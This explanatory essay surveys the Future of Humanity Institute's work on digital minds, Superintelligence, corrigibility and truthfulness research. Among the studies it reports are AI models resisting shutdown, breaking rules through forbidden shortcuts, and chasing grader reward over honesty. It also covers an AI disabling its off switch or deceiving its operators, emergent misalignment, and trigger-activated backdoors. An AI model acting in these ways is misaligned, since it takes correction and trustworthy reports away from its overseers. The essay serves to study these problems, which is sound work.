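Bostrom and Shulman thought it was not obvious whether AI systems of the time were conscious to some degree. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) suggested a way to investigate in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. Sandberg counts the paper as part of the institute's work on digital minds, although most of its 19 authors worked elsewhere. They took scientific theories of consciousness, worked out what computations each one requires, and derived 14 indicator properties:

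| Source | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback loops in perception; organised, integrated perceptions |
| Global workspace theory | Specialised modules; a shared workspace with limited capacity; broadcast of its contents to all modules; attention that depends on the system's current state |
| Higher-order theories | Top-down or noisy perception; monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise; beliefs that respond to this monitoring and guide action; a smooth "space" of perceived qualities |
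| Attention schema theory | A model of the system's own attention, used to control it |
| Predictive processing | Perception that works by predicting its inputs |
| Agency and embodiment | Learning to pursue goals; modelling how one's outputs affect one's inputs |

A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, but there is no set threshold. Butlin and colleagues examined large language models and Perceiver, a design that passes information through a small shared store, for signs of a global workspace. They looked for agency and embodiment in a language model that controls robots, a virtual rodent, and an agent that learns new tasks in a simulated 3D world. They concluded that no system in 2023 was a strong candidate, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system with these properties. AI agents have changed a great deal since then.

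The method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues adopted this as a working hypothesis, while Bostrom and Shulman hold that silicon could support consciousness as well as neurons can. The philosopher John Searle disagreed. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook, and argued that following rules does not produce understanding, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The usual reply is that a simulated calculator really does add, so the dispute is over whether simulating consciousness would also produce it.

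The philosopher David Chalmers defended the computational view by imagining that surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the chips could not support experience, his experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade without his noticing, and both seem unlikely. Bostrom's 2006 paper weakens this argument, because the quantity of the man's experience could shrink while its quality stayed the same, so he would have no change to notice. Bostrom accepted that Chalmers's conclusion might be right for other reasons.

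If the working hypothesis is false, a system could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple programs are conscious, so a developer might build a system that has some of these properties but doesn't matter morally.

### From the institute to AI welfare programmes

The institute's clearest link to recent work on AI welfare is through two of its researchers. Butlin was there when the 2023 paper came out, and Long had worked there earlier. Both later co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) with Jeff Sebo, Chalmers and others. They argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies.

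Kyle Fish, another co-author, joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, it cited the report and said the company had supported an early project behind it. That August, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and in January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude that treats the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. The promise to keep old models resembles Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to store early systems, but Anthropic may not have taken the idea from them.

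Citations provide weaker evidence of influence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* cites Shulman and Bostrom on whether the length of a pain should be measured by the clock or by how long it feels. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen also cites them when he suggests that digital minds might experience time very differently from us. Both citations show that philosophers used the paper, though others had already raised the same question about animals.

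The roadmap's influence is easier to document. Carboncopies describes a group that formed to revise it, and Zanichelli and colleagues use its definitions and measure progress from its publication. The roadmap has had a large influence on its field, but the field is very small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

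## What did Superintelligence argue, and how has it held up?

Bostrom thought brain emulation was one of several ways people might create superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains of interest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that the first such system might become powerful enough to decide humanity's future and could easily have the wrong goals unless people had learned in advance how to give it the right ones. The book's warnings about goals have held up better than its account of how AI would develop.

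*Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned work on existential risk and outgrew the rest of it. A study group at the institute discussed the book as he wrote, and some of those discussions led to separate papers. The early manuscript circulated at a January 2011 conference, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to Sandberg, the institute held a second conference in December 2012, alongside a meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people.

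### The argument

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the book for often leaving its conclusions implicit. The book's main argument is roughly as follows. People will eventually build a machine about as capable as themselves. The machine will help improve itself, so its abilities may grow very quickly. It could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for it to take over the world. If its goals conflict with human welfare, nobody will be able to correct it.

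Bostrom considered drugs, genetic selection, better-organised groups of people, links between brains and computers, brain emulation and ordinary AI as routes to superintelligence. He expected most improvements to human biology to bring diminishing returns, and genetic ones to be slow because children take years to grow up. Machines have much larger advantages. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, had worried about superintelligence for years. Its *Davis on AI capability and motivation* calculates that a scientist who thought a million times faster could do over a century of thinking in an hour, but concedes that a discovery might still have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator.

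Two years before the book, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on a particular island as its only final goal.

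Bostrom allowed for some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, because a machine could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty people use to grasp them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both versions are about what is possible, so neither can show which goals companies are likely to produce in their AI systems.

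Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that many intelligent agents would pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve almost any final goal. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Even an agent that places no value on its own survival and only wants to count grains of sand has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't count once it is off. There are exceptions, however, as an agent might deliberately change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

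Together, the two theses imply that a harmless-sounding instruction could be dangerous. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It tells jokes and does useful things while it is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it takes over the world and puts electrodes in everyone's facial muscles. Good behaviour during testing would therefore be poor evidence of good behaviour later, especially if the AI understood that its makers would change it if they disliked what they saw.

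### The take-off formula

Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the take-off. A slow one would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate take-off likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. His formula for the growth of intelligence *I* over time *t* is

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*,

where *O* is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement.

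At first, human researchers supply most of the effort. At a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to supply most of it, so optimisation power rises as the system improves. In the simplest case, *O* = *aI*, where *a* is a constant. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance is constant (*R* = *k*), then d*I*/d*t* = (*a*/*k*)*I*. Growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals.
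- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (*R* = *k*/*I*), then d*I*/d*t* = (*a*/*k*)*I*². Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time.
- If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence (*R* = *kI*), then d*I*/d*t* = *a*/*k*. Intelligence grows by the same amount each year, and there is no explosion.

The table shows all three cases for a system that starts at *I* = 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year.

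| Time | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 11 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 5 years | 6 | 148 | – |

In one of Bostrom's examples, the formula gives infinite intelligence after 18 months. No real system could reach that, and Bostrom added that physical limits would intervene first. As MIRI points out, he offered the equations only as illustrations. There is also no agreed unit for *I*.

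The equations also show why the speed of take-off affects who ends up in control. Suppose two projects follow the same path a month apart. With constant recalcitrance, the leader stays about 9 per cent ahead. With falling recalcitrance, the leader is at 12 after 11 months, when its rival is at 6, and the gap is widening fast. A single project is much more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage in the second case.

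### Is an intelligence explosion likely?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argued that recalcitrance probably rises as a system improves, because it will find the easy improvements first. Using prediction as a test case, he pointed out that a machine can't do better than perfectly accurate calculation, run faster than its hardware allows, or make up for missing data about the world by reasoning alone. These limits are real, but they could be far above human ability, and an AI company can buy more chips and collect more data. Benthall accepted that his argument was not decisive.

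The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported well enough. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper, he disputes, among other claims, Bostrom's suggestion that machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months, in line with computer hardware. Thorstad replies that enormous gains in hardware had produced much smaller gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance had been rising. Economists have found a similar pattern in research generally. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* quotes their conclusion that research productivity "is falling sharply".

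The economic modellers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have replied that rising recalcitrance doesn't rule out an explosion if optimisation power rises even faster. If doubling an AI's ability makes each AI researcher twice as productive and also earns enough money to run twice as many of them, optimisation power grows with the square of intelligence. Even if recalcitrance grows with the square root of intelligence, intelligence still reaches infinity in the formula, after two years instead of one in the units of the table. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't settle the question, though Thorstad could rightly answer that this reply only replaces one unproven assumption with another.

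By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. The feedback Bostrom described has therefore begun, but the companies may not have reached the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a post Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group in 2014, uses Google's search engine to explain the difference. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their time searching, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves them only 0.05 per cent of their time. A tool that does most of a job has a much larger effect, but the remaining work still limits the gain. If AI did 80 per cent of the work on a new model instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would be only five times faster.

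Much of the remaining work is slow because companies have to build data centres and wait for long training runs. A take-off lasting minutes or days therefore looks unlikely with present methods, but one lasting months or years is much more plausible than most critics thought in 2014.

### What the book did not foresee

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might suddenly drop because a new human-level AI could read the whole internet and quickly learn far more than any person. A commenter on Grace's post asked why such an AI would not have already read most of the internet on its way to becoming that capable. As the commenter expected, developers trained language models on a large part of the internet's text long before the models could match people at most tasks. The models also used a great deal of hardware from early on, so two of the resources that Bostrom thought might cause a sudden jump had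 already contributed to gradual progress.

The public saw much of that progress. Companies released a series of chatbots and agents, each somewhat better than the last, and researchers could study their faults before stronger ones arrived. Several companies had models of broadly similar ability in late 2026. This fits Hanson's view in his review of the book, where he doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. A small lead could still grow into a decisive advantage later if progress accelerated.

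Language models also contradicted Bostrom's 2012 expectation that it would be easier to build an AI with the goal of maximising paperclips than one with human-like values and dispositions. The most capable systems were first trained to imitate human writing, and in doing so learned in detail what people care about. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

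That answers the simplest versions of the smiling-faces story, in which a machine takes an instruction literally. But MIRI had already replied to a similar point from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought an AI that understood morality could easily be made to follow it. A person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them, and the same may be true of a machine.

### Do current models behave as the book predicted?

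Recent experiments support MIRI's distinction. Companies now train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, and the resulting behavior usually looks the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

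Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

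This is good evidence that more training of this kind can make a model give less weight to what its developers want and more to its score, even when it can tell the two apart. The percentages do not describe the public version of o3, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that may appear in some situations and not others, whereas Bostrom mostly discussed agents with one stable final goal.

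The evidence on instrumental convergence is more mixed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, describes an experiment where models solving maths problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Its more realistic test has seven office tasks, such as saving a computing job that a cost limit is about to end. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut, and most versions forbid the shortcut.

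Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, with a combined rate of about 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but stressing that the task was critical had no comparable effect. So models do sometimes break rules when it is the only way to succeed, as Bostrom's thesis would suggest, but most of those tested rarely did. Some of the shortcuts were ordinary rule-breaking rather than attempts to gain power or survive.

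*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examined versions of the OLMo-3 model from different stages of training. It warns that power-seeking behaviour does not prove that a model has a corresponding internal goal. To establish whether it does, researchers would have to look inside the model.

### Are advanced AIs goal-maximisers at all?

Thorstad's 2026 paper argues that Bostrom moved too easily from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, showing that power would be useful to an AI system isn't enough to show that AI threatens humanity. Designers would also have to produce systems so indifferent to people that the systems would accept the permanent loss of human control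 to gain power. Thorstad grants that training often gives systems slightly wrong goals, but he finds little evidence of errors that large.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that Thorstad holds back because of his scruples, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine the same ones. The disagreement is then about whether training reliably gives a machine those scruples. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o shows that a model can state the right reasons, and the o3 experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on who appears to be scoring it, but neither involved a system that could take over.

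Other critics doubt that advanced AI will have the kind of goals Bostrom described. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that superintelligent machines would have no desire for self-preservation. Bostrom's claim was that staying switched on would help them achieve their other goals, whether or not they valued it for its own sake. Drexler's objection is more fundamental, since he thought AI could provide most of its benefits as a collection of limited services. At first, language models looked more like his services than like Bostrom's agents. But customers want systems that can carry out long projects alone, and companies have trained models to do so, which has made Bostrom's picture more relevant than it was in 2020.

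### Reception and Bostrom's later views

Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book publicly, and that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Musk soon donated to the institute. He and Altman also helped to found OpenAI in 2015, so taking the book seriously did not deter them from entering the field. Sceptics such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought superintelligence was too distant to worry about, an objection that is much less convincing now.

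Bostrom has since written more about what people stand to gain. *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses what would give life meaning if the transition to superintelligence went well. In that world, machines would do every job better than people, and technology that could directly control mood and ability would make many hobbies pointless too. Bostrom thought such a life could still be extremely good. In an interview reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025), he described the goal as "full unemployment". He also named four challenges: aligning AI with human values, governing its use, respecting digital minds, and making sure our superintelligence gets along with any others that exist, such as alien ones.

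Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

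(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. He then allowed for safety research that reduces the risk over time. In most cases the best delay was no more than a few years, and he often favoured reaching AGI quickly and pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* also counted future lives, and so favoured even very long delays if they made people safer. He has not withdrawn that argument. He set future generations aside for this paper, and warned in the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. But the change of emphasis is large, and some of his admirers dislike it. Häggström's *full speed ahead* calls the case for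 acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The surgery comparison has another weakness. A patient who accepts a high risk of dying in surgery does so only for herself, but a company that launched a superintelligence would accept the risk for everyone, including people who would rather live out their 40 years.

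## What did the institute's technical AI safety research find?

The institute's technical researchers found that it is hard to design an AI that has no reason to resist correction, and that even perfect knowledge of people's behaviour would not reveal what they value. Later experiments showed that larger language models could be more likely than smaller ones to repeat common misconceptions.

The research was theoretical at first. When Daniel Dewey joined Armstrong as the second technical researcher in 2012, no AI was capable enough to resist its operators. Some early papers considered keeping a powerful AI isolated, which works only if the AI can't persuade or trick its operators into releasing it. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that staff began publishing at AI conferences partly in response.

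### Making an AI indifferent to correction

If instrumental convergence is right, most AI systems with a fixed goal will have a reason to stop people from changing it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turned against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to do so if it counted being blown up as no worse than carrying on. Designers would achieve this by adjusting the AI's utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and they would not need to understand everything in the function to do it.

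For example, suppose an AI runs a factory and gets one point for each car. Left alone, it expects to score 100. If the operators press a button, its goal changes to shutting down safely, which is worth 10 points. If the chance that they press it is *p*, the AI's expected score is

100(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 100 − 90*p*.

It gains by making *p* smaller, perhaps by disabling the button or lying to the operators. Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the outcome in which they press it, equal to the expected score without a press minus the expected score with one. Here that is 90 points, so the AI expects

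100(1 − *p*) + (10 + 90)*p* = 100,

whatever *p* is. It no longer gains anything by preventing the change or by causing it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong wrote with three MIRI researchers, proved that an AI will accept some loss to prevent a shutdown if the compensation for it is too low, and to cause one if the compensation is too high. In the second case, it might do something harmful to frighten people into pressing the shutdown button. The right amount also changes over time. If a new order raised the factory's expected output to 200 cars, the compensation would have to rise to 190.

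Even with the right compensation, the AI has no reason to make sure that the machines it builds will also shut down. Suppose making them obey the button would cost one car, and a shutdown that they ignored would be a disaster worth −1,000 points:

| | Machines obey | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Score if somebody does | 10 | −1,000 |
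| Compensation | 89 | 1,100 |
| Expected total | 99 | 100 |

The AI saves the one car, because the compensation makes up for any disaster.

Soares and colleagues called another flaw "managing the news". An AI will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must have landed heads. The compensation depends on the expected score without a press, which is now 10, so the AI builds the arm. A more powerful AI might plan to do damage whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down.

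This trick works only if the AI can influence when someone presses the button. In Armstrong's original proof, the event is random and independent of everything before it, ideally a quantum measurement, so the AI can't connect it to bad news. But people want a shutdown button they can press in response to what the AI does. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. To them, the problem with new machines seemed harder, because the method's central idea is to compensate the AI for what it loses in a shutdown.

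The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version that sets the compensation at whatever the AI expects when it reaches the button. The AI may still find a way around the button, or turn itself into a system without one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extended the idea to a robot at a concert venue. The robot's job is to give wristbands to visitors who seem old enough to drink, and later to serve drinks. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point if it asks for identification, or if a human, who spot-checks 1 visitor in 100, finds that it made a mistake. Half the visitors are adults. The robot earns about 0.50 points per visitor if it judges them by appearance, but 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband.

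One solution is to reward the robot for serving people who would have received a wristband if it had checked everybody's identification. Handing out more wristbands doesn't change who those people are. However, the reward then no longer depends on who actually receives a wristband, so this version is unsuitable if people want to use the actual event to steer the AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke offered other versions for that purpose, and hoped that later research would produce AI that helps people to correct it.

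In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed proposals for building AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, and found none that met all the criteria in *Corrigibility*. An improved form of indifference gives an AI a reason to prepare for a shutdown and to build machines that obey, but no reason to keep people properly informed. Another approach has the AI treat human instructions as evidence of what people want. This works if the instructions are ideal, but the AI may ignore them if people make mistakes or if its own initial beliefs are wrong.

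Carey and Everitt also proved that an AI will do no harm on average if it always obeys a request to shut down, makes sure that people request a shutdown whenever they should, and never makes itself so indispensable that a shutdown would be harmful. But designers would still have to find a way to teach it when people should make that request.

These methods are hard to apply to language models because nobody writes down a language model's utility function, so there is no formula to adjust. Their flaws are still a useful warning that an AI with no incentive to resist being switched off may also have no incentive to keep the switch working.

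### Learning despite interruptions

AI that learns by trial and error has a related problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. Its operators wanted to keep it dry, but they have taught it to avoid its more important job. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch.

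"Safely Interruptible Agents", which Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind co-wrote, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. In the paper, an interruption temporarily replaces a learning agent's own choice of action. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, both add the reward they have just received to a discounted estimate of what comes next:

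- Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action the agent actually takes

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose it is 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 points at every step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also go somewhere else and earn 1 point at every step, which is worth 2. If people interrupt it there at least half the time, and it earns nothing when they do, going is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa learns from the interrupted actions, so it stays where it is to avoid the interruptions. Q-learning updates its estimates using only the best available action, so it still learns that going is worth 2. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

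MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) welcomed this as a new approach to making AI accept correction, but the guarantee is narrow. The proof for Q-learning assumes a limited world in which the agent can return to every situation and try every action again, so it doesn't cover irreversible accidents. The button must also sometimes fail at first so that the agent explores enough, with its reliability rising towards 100 per cent. And the paper assumes the operators have given the agent the right rewards. If they haven't, the agent will go back to doing the wrong thing after each interruption.

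Ignoring interruptions can also be unhelpful. If people switch a robot off at two every morning, it should finish or secure its work first, and Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution. They left open whether their approach would work for policy-search algorithms, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Companies now mostly use such algorithms for reinforcement learning of language models.

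### Why behaviour does not reveal values

A shutdown button would matter less if an AI shared people's values. One plan is to have the AI learn its values from people, but Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that this can give it a reason to manipulate them. The AI still acts on its current values while it is learning new ones, so it may try to influence what people teach it.

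Because people make mistakes, an AI that tries to learn their values by watching what they do has to work out both what someone values and how that person turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an AI cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. Sören Mindermann did his part of the work at the institute.

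Suppose a woman always takes an umbrella when it rains. She may want to stay dry and choose a sensible way to do it. She may want to get wet and always choose the worst way to do it. Or she may have no preference and take the umbrella by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer would not show which is correct.

Scientists often choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. If *p* is the way she plans and *R* is what she values, reversing both leaves her behaviour unchanged:

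(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

A program needs only a few extra symbols for the two minus signs, so the claim that she wants to get wet is almost as simple as the claim that she wants to stay dry. An AI that accepted the claim that she wants to get wet would try to do the opposite of what she wants.

The reflex explanation is probably simpler than the truth, because a realistic account of a person has to include many biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the strength of this effect for each person and each product. The claim that the reflex explanation is simpler is a conjecture supported by examples. The result about opposite values has a proof, but it requires a reasonable choice of programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable".

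Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an AI needs some assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and can't get all of them from watching behaviour. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they presumably share such assumptions. Owain Evans, another researcher at the institute, had already worked on methods that assume particular human failings, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

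Language models have made the problem less severe in practice, because they learn a lot about human values from text. But that text records people's judgements about motives as well as their behaviour, so the models' success doesn't refute the argument.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler set out his alternative to Bostrom's goal-driven agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected each AI service to have a limited task and limited resources. One service might design a bridge, another check the design for faults, and a third estimate the cost, while people decided whether to build it. AI could also speed up AI research one task at a time, without any single system rewriting itself. In Sandberg's summary, an economy of such services would avoid some of the risks of agents and be closer to what engineers and companies were likely to build anyway.

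The main weakness of this view is that approval takes time. A company that lets AI make decisions may outcompete one that waits for people to check each plan. Services could also behave like an agent if somebody links them and gives them a common aim.

Sandberg says that Drexler's report, written just before the rise of large language models, prefigured many later developments, and he is partly right. Companies run thousands of copies of a model at once, give each a task and a budget, and often use other models to check the results. AI research is also being automated task by task, much as Drexler expected. But he thought of services as mostly specialised, whereas a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. Agents that work alone for a day or more also need the kind of planning that he hoped people could mostly avoid building. The report is now more useful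 as advice on organising AI systems than as a forecast of what companies would build.

### Testing language models for truthfulness

By then some of the institute's researchers had moved from theory to experiments. In 2017, Evans and three colleagues had a person watch an AI play Atari games and block its disastrous moves. A second system then learned to block them. After about four hours of human supervision, it could prevent all simple disasters but was less successful with complicated ones.

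In Evans's best-known experiment at the institute, *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They wanted to find what they called imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model makes because its training text makes them likely. A larger model should be better at multiplying large numbers, but it might also be more likely to repeat a superstition, because it imitates its training text more accurately.

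They wrote the first 437 questions by trial and error, discarding any that the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. They used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it said nothing false, so "no comment" was acceptable, and they scored separately whether answers were informative:

| | Human participant | Best model (GPT-3) |
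|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 94% | 58% |
| Truthful and informative | 87% | 21% |
| False and informative | 6% | 42% |

The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model produced the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest repeated the superstition about seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size.

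The human score came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. The selection of questions made the largest GPT-3 model score lower than it would have on a random set. But other model families showed the same pattern, and larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions in the same format. The selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger. That suggestion has held up well, as models trained on human feedback scored higher on truthfulness. The finding that larger models do worse applies to models trained only to imitate text, not to the assistants people use now.

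TruthfulQA is no longer a good test of leading models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so models may have learned them in training. In January 2025, Alex Turner and a colleague showed that simple rules could answer nearly 80 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly from the answer options alone. Evans, Lin and a colleague then released a version with two options per question to remove this weakness. A high score, particularly on the original multiple-choice version, is weak evidence that a model is honest.

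### What former staff did elsewhere

Some of the most influential work by the institute's technical researchers came after they left. Jan Leike spent six months there before joining DeepMind, where he helped to develop learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, one model learns to predict which they prefer, and a second learns to produce outputs that the first predicts they will prefer. The 2017 paper that showed the method could work for complex tasks came from OpenAI and DeepMind rather than the institute. Companies later used the method to turn language models into chatbots. Armstrong later co-founded the company Aligned AI.

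Evans now leads Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, where he has continued to study what models learn from their training text. In 2023 he and his colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. For example, GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, but often couldn't name her son when given her name.

In February 2025, Evans, Jan Betley and others reported a more worrying result, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, for instance, and gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

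When the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code. A version of the work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The questions were chosen to reveal the problem, so these rates don't show how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

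Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns inside affected models that seemed to correspond to a villainous character. Retraining on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour, which is reassuring for developers who notice the problem. But some models in the insecure-code experiment behaved badly only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, and a developer who didn't know the trigger could easily miss the fault.

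## How did AI governance grow into a field and a separate organisation?

The institute's work on AI governance began with the worry that, even if researchers learned how to build safe AI, a company or country that feared losing to a rival might not take the time to do it. The staff wrote about this problem for several years before they had a team for it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

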